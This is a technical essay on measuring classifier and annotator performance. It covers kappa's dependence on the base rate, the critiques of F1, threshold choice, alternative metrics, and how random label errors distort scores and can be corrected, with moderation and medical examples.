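The other labellers matched the reference on 49.1% of exact labels and 90.2% of the Good/Poor groupings. This was about as often as the reference annotator matched their own earlier labels, although the two comparisons used different sets of pictures. Without the retest, one could easily have blamed the labellers for poor work. Bible and colleagues recommend using measured agreement to decide how fine the categories should be, and reporting accuracy on the coarse groups alongside exact accuracy.

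Test-retest results can also be expressed in the metric that the evaluator will use for the model. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators tagged errors in descriptions of video clips and later tagged 90 of the descriptions again. Treating the first pass as the reference and the second as a model's output gave F1 scores for the Italian descriptions that ranged from 0.74 for English-sounding phrasing to 0.31 for a missing name. A model with an F1 of 0.31 on missing names would look useless, yet it would have matched the first pass as well as the annotators' own second pass did. (There were only 26 occurrences of that tag, so the figure is rough.)

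In other tasks, people are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But different annotators agreed only weakly on whether two responses had similar meanings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, like kappa, but allows for ordered scales and many raters. These results suggest stable differences of opinion, which averaging repeated ratings from one person wouldn't remove.

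If the delay in a test-retest study is short, raters may remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that the method also takes time and money, and that the extra work can make tired annotators careless, which would make them look less consistent.

### Why kappa depends on the base rate

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa because raw agreement can be high by chance when nearly all items belong to one class. But kappa varies with the base rate, so two studies with the same raw agreement can have very different kappas.

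Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, using data from two examiners who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding based on their left eyes. The researchers then altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, without changing the seven disagreements.

| | Real data | Rebalanced data |
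|---|---|---|
| Both examiners say yes | 52 | 27 |
| Only the first says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second says yes | 1 | 1 |
| Both say no | 1 | 26 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 86% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.77 |

In the real data, the examiners said yes to 97% and 88% of the eyes. Two people saying yes at random at those rates would agree 86% of the time, so the examiners had little room to beat chance. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give a more extreme case in which two raters both say yes to 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other ten, five each way. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is −0.05.

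The low kappa for the dogs does reflect a real problem. At least one examiner said no for eight of the eyes, but both said no for only one of those eight. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each answer, using the same formula as F1. In the real data, agreement is 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". In the rebalanced data, it is 88% for both answers.

Kappa can fall when positives become rarer, even if the raters stay just as accurate. Suppose two raters are each right on 95% of positives and 95% of negatives, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of items whatever the base rate. But kappa drops from 0.81 when half the items are truly positive to 0.45 when only 5% are, because a larger share of the raters' "yes" answers are mistakes, and independent mistakes rarely fall on the same item.

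The 2021 NeurIPS experiment shows the difference between raw agreement and kappa. The two committees agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of papers, with a kappa of 0.34. The conference also selects a few papers for talks or other special attention. One committee chose 29 of the 882 papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Raw agreement on that selection was about 95%, but kappa was 0.08.

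One proposed remedy is the *prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa*, which is twice the raw agreement minus one. It is 0.77 for both sets of dog data. But since it depends only on raw agreement, it adds no information and doesn't show that the examiners had trouble with the rare answer. Verbal scales that call a given kappa "good" or "poor" don't help either. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which simulated several agreement measures at different base rates, considers such universal cut-offs inappropriate. Publishing all four counts is safer, because readers can then calculate raw agreement, kappa and the agreement on each answer.

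## Choosing the metric

Readers who have all four cells of the confusion matrix can calculate any metric. But an evaluator who has to pick the best of several models usually needs a single number, and the choice of metric can change which model ranks first. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) ranked four standard classifiers on two public datasets with ten metrics, and the order depended heavily on the metric.

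To see what each metric rewards, assume for now that every reference label is correct. (Wrong labels distort the metrics in different ways, which the next section covers.)

### Accuracy and the base rate

If 5% of comments are violations, a rule that passes every comment is 95% accurate and catches nothing. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) calls this the "accuracy paradox". It follows from the way accuracy combines recall and specificity. At base rate p,

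accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity,

so at a base rate of 5%, specificity counts 19 times as much as recall.

Accuracy can also mislead when positives are common. Hand and colleagues imagine a disease where patients have a 45% to 49% chance of being sick, whatever their symptoms. Calling everyone healthy then gives the highest possible accuracy, although nearly half the patients are sick. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, which Hand and colleagues think is wrong for most problems.

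### F1 and the base rate

A rule that always says no has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. This is one reason researchers prefer F1 when positives are rare. But a rule that always says yes has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, which gives it

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

The table compares these rules with the moderation model from the first example. The model's recall stays at 0.75 and its specificity at 0.875, and only the base rate changes.

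| | Base rate 0.05 | Base rate 0.27 | Base rate 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always saying no | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F1 of always saying yes | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| F1 of the model | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy of the model | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The model's F1 more than doubles even though the model has not improved. An F1 of 0.60 would be far above the score from always answering yes when the base rate is 5%, but slightly below it when the base rate is 44%. F1 scores from datasets with different base rates are therefore not comparable unless each is reported with its always-yes score. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) gives always-yes scores of 0.46 to 0.52 for three public datasets on breast cancer, credit risk and diabetes.

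Swapping the positive class can change F1 far more than it did in the first moderation example. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, gives an example from part-of-speech labeling. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10%. A program that always answers "noun" has an F1 of 0.95 if nouns are the positive class and 0 if verbs are. Powers reports that developers commonly raised their F-scores by making programs guess this way instead of using the context.

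Since false positives and false negatives enter the F1 formula only as a sum, models with very different errors can get the same score. Christen and colleagues give three sets of results for 1,000 items, 300 of them positive:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 250 | 195 | 280 |
| False positives | 100 | 12 | 148 |
| False negatives | 50 | 105 | 20 |
| True negatives | 600 | 688 | 552 |
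| Precision | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

A clinic screening for a dangerous disease would probably want Model C because it misses only 20 cases, while a platform that bans users automatically would probably want Model B because it wrongly flags only 12.

### Why maximising F1 leads to over-flagging

Many models output a probability for each item, and a decision threshold turns it into a yes or a no. Marking an item positive when its probability exceeds 0.5 gives the highest accuracy. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. The result assumes *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that, for example, 30% of the items with a probability of 0.3 are positive.

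The rule follows from how F1 changes when one more item is marked positive. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of items the model marks positive plus the number that really are positive. Suppose the current score is F and the next item has probability s of being positive. Marking it positive adds 2s to the numerator on average and always adds 1 to the denominator, so the score goes up only if 2s is greater than F, or s is greater than F/2. The evaluator can therefore work down from the most probable item and stop when the next one's probability falls below half the current score.

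Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5, and on a hard task it is much lower. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are violations, and a model can only sort the comments into three groups: 100 comments with a 60% chance of being violations, 400 with a 25% chance, and 500 with an 8% chance.

| | Flag none | Flag the top 100 | Flag the top 500 | Flag all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 0 | 60 | 160 | 200 |
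| Wrong flags | 0 | 40 | 340 | 800 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The best F1 is 0.46, so the threshold is half that, 0.23, and the model flags comments with a 25% chance of a positive label. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong. On an easier task with a best F1 of 0.90, the threshold would be 0.45 and the model would not flag the same comments.

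Flagging 500 comments might still be the right policy. It does less harm than flagging 100 if a missed violation is more than three times as bad as a wrong flag. But an evaluator who maximises F1 never makes that judgement. In general, a threshold of t makes sense if a missed positive is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. For the F1 threshold, this ratio is (2 − F)/F, where F is the best attainable score:

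| Best attainable F1 | Threshold | Implied harm of a missed positive, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.46 | 0.23 | 3.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 |

Maximizing F1 implies that a missed violation does more harm when the task is harder, even though the harm to users is the same. As Lipton and colleagues point out, a threshold chosen from the harm each kind of error does would depend only on that harm, while the F1 threshold depends on which other items are in the batch. A comment with a 30% chance of being a violation is flagged if the best attainable F1 for its batch is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8.

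In the extreme case, a model has no information and gives every item a probability equal to the base rate, p. The best threshold for F1 is then p/(1 + p), which is always below p, so the model flags every item. Lipton and colleagues found something close to this when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles, setting a threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 across terms. The model assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. It could hardly recognise articles about platypuses, and its best F1 for that term was below 0.0005. Anyone looking at that score alone would have rejected the model, but the score was hard to notice in an average over thousands of terms.

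*F-beta*, the weighted version of F1, treats recall as β times as important as precision. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proves that the optimal threshold for F-beta is the best attainable F-beta score divided by 1 + β². With β = 2, the threshold cannot exceed 0.2.

### How kappa and F1 are related

Kappa is 0 for both always-yes and always-no, so it may seem to measure something quite different from F1. When true negatives are very numerous, though, the two are almost equal. In terms of the four cells,

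kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)].

If we divide kappa's numerator and denominator by TN and let TN grow while the other cells stay fixed, the numerator approaches 2TP and the denominator approaches (TP + FP) + (TP + FN) = 2TP + FP + FN, so kappa approaches F1.

Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed out in 2005 that kappa approaches F1 as the number of true negatives grows. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates this with 227 true positives and 81 errors. F1 is 0.849 however many true negatives there are. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 true negatives, and the same formula gives 0.81 with 1,000 and 0.845 with 10,000.

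This makes F1 useful even when neither set of labels is treated as correct. When two people highlight passages in a document, there is no fixed list of possible passages, so we can't count the ones both people left unmarked. Kappa can't be calculated without that count, but F1 doesn't use it and can stand in for kappa. It also means that reporting kappa beside F1 adds little when positives are very rare.

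### The dispute over F1

F1 comes from document retrieval. Van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval* proposed a measure of how well a search system finds relevant documents, and F1 is one minus an equally weighted version of it. A search engine correctly leaves out a vast and unknown number of irrelevant documents, and adding more of them to the collection shouldn't improve its score. In 1992, the Message Understanding Conference, a competition in extracting information from text, adopted the measure. The name "F" was apparently borrowed by accident from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book. The measure then spread to medicine, computer vision and other fields. Christen and colleagues found that many researchers who used it gave no reason beyond its popularity.

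Their main objection is that negatives usually matter outside document retrieval. A healthy patient, for example, cares about getting a correct negative diagnosis. They also object that F1 has no direct meaning, because precision and recall each estimate a probability but their harmonic mean does not. Van Rijsbergen had argued for the harmonic mean by assuming that users will give up less and less precision for each further gain in recall. Christen and colleagues reply that other averages, such as the geometric mean, also fit that assumption.

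They also show that F1 is a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall whose weights depend on the model's own results. Recall gets a weight of 0.46 for Model A above, 0.59 for Model B and 0.41 for Model C. They compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. The threshold rule leads to a similar conclusion, because the implied penalty for a missed positive changes with the model's best score. This argument doesn't require writing F1 as an arithmetic mean, which a defender of F1 could say is unnecessary.

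The strongest criticism of F1 comes from medical statistics. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be *proper*, which means that the correct probabilities are expected to score at least as well as any wrong ones. It should also measure either statistical performance alone or the consequences of decisions, with explicit weights for errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both, and the version published in a medical journal, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), repeats the finding.

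Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the first criterion with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On data from 894 women, it underestimated the risk. When they corrected the probabilities, F1 and accuracy got markedly worse at the recommended threshold of 10%, so an evaluator choosing by F1 would have kept the less accurate probabilities. The scores fell because the correction moved more women above the threshold, which raised recall but lowered specificity and precision.

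The case for F1 is strongest when positives are rare. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that agreement on negatives then dominates the overall agreement rate, and recommends measuring agreement on the positives separately. An example from Hand and colleagues shows the benefit. Suppose one card transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector is right on 99% of the frauds and 99% of the legitimate transactions. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 0.99. But 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate, so investigators would spend most of their time on false alarms. The detector's F1 is 0.17, which makes the problem hard to miss. (Precision, at 0.09, makes it even clearer.)

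Hand and colleagues, two of whom had also written the critical review, treat F1's omission of true negatives as a property, not a flaw. Whether it is appropriate depends on the purpose. Van Calster and colleagues limit their criticism to clinical decisions and leave open whether F1 suits tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where nobody can define the true negatives. F1 seems reasonable when correct negatives are uncountable or unimportant, but even then precision and recall should appear beside it, because they show which kind of error the model makes.

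Evaluators who want a number that is easier to interpret can use *F-star*, defined as TP/(TP + FP + FN), which always ranks models in the same order as F1. In the first moderation example, F-star is 150/300, or 0.50, which means the model and the moderators agreed on half of the comments that at least one of them called violations.

### The alternatives

Most of the alternatives also depend on the threshold. The table compares flagging the top 100 comments with flagging the top 500, using the earlier model that sorts comments into three groups.

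| Metric | Flag the top 100 | Flag the top 500 | Best score without looking at the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.625 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

F1 and balanced accuracy favour flagging 500 comments, while accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation favour flagging 100.

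**Balanced accuracy** is the accuracy the model would have if positives and negatives were equally common. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024) shows that it doesn't change with the base rate as long as recall and specificity stay the same, which makes it useful for comparing results across datasets. However, it can be high even when there are many false alarms, as in the fraud example, where it was 0.99. Maximising it also treats a missed positive as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the base rate, or 19 times as bad at a base rate of 5%.

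**The Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the model's decisions and the labels, with each yes counted as 1 and each no as 0:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and stays the same if the evaluator swaps the classes. For a rule that always gives the same answer, the formula is 0/0, which evaluators usually count as 0. Like kappa, the Matthews correlation varies with the base rate. As true negatives grow, it approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall. *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives this limit for models that make only one kind of error. Van Calster and colleagues find both the Matthews correlation and F1 hard to interpret.

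**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. It measures how well the model ranks items and ignores the threshold, so it is the same for both flagging policies. Dividing every probability by 100 wouldn't change it either, although a doctor using those probabilities would then treat almost nobody. Van Calster and colleagues list AUC among the essential measures, while Christen and colleagues say that nobody should use it to compare classifiers, because it averages over thresholds in a way that differs from one classifier to another. Both groups would want a different measure for a decision at a known threshold. AUC also requires scores, so it can't describe a person who only answers yes or no.

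**Cost-weighted error** requires the evaluator to state how bad each type of error is. If a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrong flag, the weighted error is 5 × 140 + 40 = 740 for flagging the top 100 comments and 5 × 40 + 340 = 540 for flagging the top 500. If a missed violation is only twice as bad, the totals are 320 and 420, so flagging the top 100 is better.

Medical researchers often use a related measure called *net benefit*. At threshold t, it is

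TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. The 10% threshold for ADNEX means that doctors would accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. At that threshold the model correctly identified 414 of 434 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Its F1 was 0.82 and its AUC was 0.91. But recommending advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model spared 296 women an unnecessary operation and missed 20 cancers, each of which counts as much as nine such operations, so most of the gain disappears.

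Agreeing on how to weigh false positives against false negatives is hard. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues calculated net benefit across that whole range, and at every threshold the model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one. An evaluator who can't settle on one weighting can also calculate net benefit across a range of thresholds.

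### The two definitions of macro-F1

Researchers often choose macro-F1 because their classes are unequal in size, but the name refers to two formulas. The one introduced earlier is the simple average of the classes' F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall separately across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the first moderation example, the formulas give 0.78 and 0.79 respectively.

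Opitz and Burst (2019) prove in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the difference can reach 0.5 and that the two formulas can rank models differently. Suppose 998 of 1,000 items belong to class X and two to class Y, and a model labels one X item correctly and calls everything else Y. It is wrong on 997 items. The average of its two F1 scores is 0.003, but the F1 of its average precision and average recall is 0.50, because X has perfect precision and Y has perfect recall, which brings both averages to about 0.50. Averaging the F1 scores gives the more sensible answer here. A paper that reports macro-F1 should state which formula it used.

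Macro-F1 also doesn't give classes equal influence in practice. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels with base rates of 0.5 and 0.1. Always predicting yes for both gives an average F1 of 0.42. Predicting the rare label perfectly would raise the average to 0.84, while predicting the common one perfectly would raise it to only 0.59. *Micro-F1*, which pools the counts from all classes before calculating F1, avoids this, but Opitz shows it equals accuracy when every item belongs to exactly one class.

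### Matching the metric to the purpose

The evaluator should choose the metric before seeing the results, because there are so many metrics that almost any model can look best on one of them. The evaluator should also report how a trivial rule scores on the same items, next to the model's score.

| Purpose of the evaluation | Suitable metric | Trivial rule to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Count mistakes when both kinds are equally harmful | Accuracy | Always give the more common answer |
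| Find rare positives when correct negatives don't matter | Precision, recall and F1 | Always say yes: F1 = 2p/(1 + p) |
| Compare results across different base rates | Balanced accuracy, with recall and specificity | Always give the same answer: 0.50 |
| Measure agreement beyond chance | Kappa, with all four counts | Always give the same answer: 0 |
| Compare rankings before anyone has set a threshold | AUC | Give every item the same score: 0.50 |
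| Decide whether to use a model | Cost-weighted error or net benefit | Always say yes or always say no, whichever does less harm |

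## How random label errors change the score, and when it can be corrected

The previous section assumed that every reference label was correct. Now suppose that moderators make random errors, catching 80% of real violations and correctly passing 95% of acceptable comments. On 1,000 comments with 200 real violations, they flag 160 of the violations and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 acceptable comments. A perfect model disagrees with them on the 40 violations they missed and the 40 comments they wrongly flagged, so its measured accuracy is 0.92 and its measured F1 is 0.80.

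### The best score a model can expect

The perfect model's score also depends on how common violations are. In the table, the moderators' error rates stay fixed and only the number of real violations among the 1,000 comments changes.

| | 500 real violations | 200 real violations | 50 real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled as violations | 425 | 200 | 87.5 |
| Perfect model's accuracy | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
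| Perfect model's precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Perfect model's recall | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Perfect model's F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Perfect model's balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

(Fractions such as 87.5 are averages over many possible sets of slips.)

The perfect model's precision always equals the share of real violations that the moderators catch. Its recall equals the share of positive labels that are correct, which falls as violations become rarer. With 50 real violations, 47.5 of the 87.5 positive labels are mistakes. Accuracy rises as violations become rarer, because the moderators mislabel acceptable comments at a lower rate than violations.

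If the label errors are random, no model can have a higher expected accuracy or F1 than these scores. Accuracy is highest when a model marks every comment with more than a 50% chance of a positive label. For F1, the best threshold is half the highest attainable score, or 0.29 in the last column. Real violations have an 80% chance of a positive label and other comments have a 5% chance, so marking exactly the real violations is best for both metrics. An F1 of 0.55 on the last dataset would be close to the maximum of about 0.58, even though it would look poor.

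Accuracy and F1 don't change if the model's answers and the labels are swapped, so a perfect model's score against the labels equals the labels' score against the true answers. An evaluator can therefore estimate this ceiling by checking a random sample of labels.

If several people have labelled each item, the share who said yes gives another route to the ceiling. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give formulas for the best possible balanced accuracy and AUC. If an item has probability q of a positive label and the base rate is p, the lowest possible balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) is the average over items of

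½ × min(q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This formula gives a best balanced accuracy of 0.69 for the three groups of comments in the previous section, which have chances of 60%, 25% and 8%. Flagging the top 500 comments reached that score, so no other rule could have done better. The formula needs good estimates of q. With only two or three raters per item, the shares are too extreme and the estimated ceiling is too high.

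### A ranking that label errors reverse

Label errors don't lower every model's F1 by the same proportion. Take the dataset with 50 real violations and two imperfect models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations marked | 30 | 40 |
| Acceptable comments marked | 5 | 28 |
| Marked comments with a positive label | 24.25 | 33.4 |
| F1 against the true answers | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| F1 against the labels | 0.40 | 0.43 |

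Model A marks 35 comments as violations, 30 correctly and five wrongly. The moderators labelled 80% of the 30 and 5% of the five as violations, so 24.25 of the model's marks match their labels. Its observed F1 is 2 × 24.25 / (35 + 87.5), or 0.40.

The threshold rule for F1 explains the reversal. Marking extra comments raises F1 only if the share of positives among them is more than half the current score. Model B marks 33 more comments than Model A, including ten more real violations. Against the true answers, the share is 0.30 and half of Model A's F1 is 0.35, so the extra marks lower the score. Against the labels, the share is 0.28 and half of Model A's F1 is only 0.20, so the extra marks raise it.

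Most of the label errors here are acceptable comments labelled as violations, which favours the model that flags more. If the moderators' only errors were missed violations, the distortion would favour the model that flags less.

Accuracy can also rank models wrongly when the labels are less reliable for one class. With these moderators, finding one more real violation adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 expected matches with the labels, while one more false alarm removes 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A model with ten more hits and eight more false alarms than Model A would therefore match fewer labels on average, even though it classifies more cases correctly.

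### Why balanced accuracy keeps the order

Write R and S for a model's recall and specificity against the true answers. Let α be the share of positive labels that are wrong, and β the share of negative labels that are wrong. Among the comments labelled positive, a share 1 − α are real violations, which the model marks with probability R. The other α are acceptable comments, which it marks with probability 1 − S. Therefore

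observed recall = (1 − α)R + α(1 − S),

and by the same reasoning

observed specificity = (1 − β)S + β(1 − R).

These are the equations that Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, write in terms of error rates. Averaging them and subtracting one half gives

observed balanced accuracy − ½ = (1 − α − β) × (true balanced accuracy − ½).

The factor 1 − α − β depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every model. As long as α + β is below 1, the model with the higher true balanced accuracy also has the higher expected score. Blanchard and colleagues credit Menon and co-authors (2015) with proving that balanced error is the only measure based on the two error rates for which the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on the true answers, whatever the noise rates and the base rate. The same equation holds with AUC in place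 of balanced accuracy.

In the example, α is 47.5/87.5 = 0.543 and β is 10/912.5 = 0.011, so the factor is 0.446. Model A's balanced accuracy falls from 0.797 to 0.633 and Model B's from 0.885 to 0.672. Model B still scores higher on average because it finds more violations, but the gap shrinks from 8.8 points to 3.9, and the order could reverse by chance on a small test set. The factor also depends on the base rate. With 200 real violations it is 0.75, so noisy labels make balanced accuracy hard to compare across datasets, even if the raters are equally careful.

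The derivation assumes that the model is as likely to mark a mislabelled comment as a correctly labelled one of the same true class. This assumption fails when the same comments are difficult for both raters and models. Suppose that, of 200 real violations, the moderators catch all 100 obvious ones and 60 of the 100 subtle ones. They still catch 80% overall and wrongly label 5% of acceptable comments. The next two models mark no acceptable comments.

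| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations found | 100 | 60 |
| Subtle violations found | 40 | 90 |
| True balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Observed balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Model D is better, but its strength is in finding violations that the moderators often miss, and those finds count against it.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study noise that varies from item to item. They consider this reasonable for human labels because people make more mistakes on harder items. They show that such noise can change which classifier is best by balanced accuracy or F1. A model improves its balanced accuracy by marking as positive any item whose chance of a positive label exceeds the overall rate of positive labels. If moderators label 8.75% of all comments as violations but mislabel 30% of harmless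 sarcastic ones, a model raises its balanced accuracy against those labels by flagging every sarcastic comment.

Accuracy is more robust in this respect, because its best classifier stays the same if each item's label is wrong less than half the time, at a rate that depends only on the item. This guarantee covers only the best possible classifier, so label errors can still put other models in the wrong order. Model C also beats Model D on observed accuracy, 0.91 to 0.88, although Model D is right more often. For AUC, Menon and colleagues prove that the best ranking of items stays the best under a broad class of noise in which labels are least reliable on the most ambiguous items.

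### Correcting the score when the error rates are known

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let r and s be the labels' recall and specificity, and π the share of items that are truly positive. The share labelled positive is

y = πr + (1 − π)(1 − s),

and solving for π gives

π = (y + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

With r = 0.80 and s = 0.95, the denominator is 0.75. If the moderators label 8.75% of comments as violations, the real share is 0.0375/0.75, or 5%.

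The evaluator can apply the same formula to the comments that a model marked. Model A marked 35, of which 24.25 had positive labels, so an estimated (24.25 − 0.05 × 35)/0.75 = 30 of them are real violations. With 50 real violations overall, Model A's corrected F1 is 60/85 = 0.71. Model B's is 0.68, so the correction restores the right order of the two models.

Estimating the overall share of violations requires only that r and s are correct for these comments. Correcting a model's score also requires *independent errors*, meaning that among comments with the same true answer, the model is no more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong. Otherwise, r and s would be different for the comments the model marked than for the full set.

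The result can be very sensitive to the assumed rates. In the first moderation example, the model flagged 250 comments and matched 150 of the 200 positive labels. If the moderators catch 80% of real violations, the correction gives:

| Assumed specificity of the labels | Estimated real violations | Estimated violations found by the model | Corrected recall | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 231 | 186 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
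| 0.95 | 200 | 183 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 143 | 179 | 1.25 | Impossible |

In the last row, the model finds more violations than exist, so at least one assumption behind that row must be wrong. The first two rows look equally plausible, though, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

Medical statisticians have used equivalent corrections for recall and specificity since Gart and Buck (1966). *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested a correction by Staquet and co-authors in simulations where the reference test's error rates were known. When errors were independent and 30% of patients had the disease, the corrected estimates were close to the truth, even if the new test was better than the reference. Uncorrected recall was more than ten points too low. Brenner's alternative correction gave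 worse estimates than no correction.

The Staquet correction could give impossible values when the disease affected fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients. Both corrections failed when the two tests tended to make the same errors, unless that tendency was slight.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found the same contrast in clinical data. They scored a cell test against biopsies, which had a recall of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91, and the correction raised the test's recall from 0.65 to 0.89. For two devices that detect tooth decay, the correction gave impossible recalls of 1.04 and 1.09. Only about 5% of the teeth had the kind of decay being tested for, so small errors in the assumed rates had a large effect.

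### When the model repeats the labels' errors

One observed score can fit a range of true scores, as the earlier example of a model with 80% measured accuracy showed. Resnick and colleagues work through a case in which half of the items are truly positive, the labels are right on 90% of each class, and a model matches 90% of the labels. Out of 1,000 items, 100 are labeled wrong. The model is right on all 1,000 if it repeats none of the wrong labels, but on only 800 if it repeats them all, because it then also gets 100 correctly labeled items wrong. An observed accuracy of 90% therefore fits a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%.

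More generally, if e is the share of wrong labels and x is the share of items on which the model repeats a wrong label, then

true accuracy = observed accuracy + e − 2x.

Each repeated error counts twice because the model gets a match for a wrong answer and also misses the correct one. In the example, where e is 10%, assuming independent errors gives x = 0 and a true accuracy of 100%, the most favourable result. If the model repeats a quarter of the wrong labels, its true accuracy is 95%.

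The same equation applies when two models are scored on the same labels. Without an assumption about x, we can be certain that the higher-scoring model is more accurate only if its observed lead exceeds 2e. If 8% of the labels are wrong, the lead must be more than 16 percentage points.

Resnick and colleagues cite a correction by Lam and Stork (2003) that assumes independence, but they think this assumption is generally unsafe. They are probably right when nobody has checked any labels. An evaluator who has true answers for a random sample can test the assumption by comparing the model's accuracy on correctly and incorrectly labelled items of the same true class. But they can also estimate the model's accuracy directly from that sample, so they need the correction much less.

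### Estimating the error rates without true answers

*Latent-class models* use only the answers from several raters to estimate both the labels' error rates and the share of items that are truly positive. They treat the true answer as an unobserved class, and the estimates are the values that best explain how often each combination of answers occurs. An evaluator can include the AI model as another rater to estimate its recall and specificity.

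Whether the raters' error rates can be estimated from their answers alone depends partly on how many quantities the data can determine. With two raters there are five unknowns, because each rater has two error rates and the base rate is also unknown. Their answers supply only three independent frequencies, since the shares of yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no add up to 1. Three raters supply seven frequencies for seven unknowns. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) applies to this case and requires at least three raters. The Hui–Walter method (1980) needs only two, who rate two groups of items with different base rates, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns.

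For example, suppose two moderators judge one set of comments that users have reported and another set drawn at random:

| | Reported comments | Random comments |
|---|---|---|
| Each moderator says yes | 42.5% | 8.75% |
| Both say yes | 32.1% | 3.4% |

Under the method's assumptions, only one set of values fits these figures. Half of the reported comments and 5% of the random ones are violations, and each moderator catches 80% of violations and correctly passes 95% of other comments.

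Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use both methods to check whether a model's probabilities are accurate. The assumptions they list include:

- The raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.
- Each rater has the same error rates in both groups. Reported comments might break this condition if they are harder to judge.
- At least one rater is known to say yes more often to true positives than to true negatives. Otherwise the data would fit equally well with the two classes swapped.

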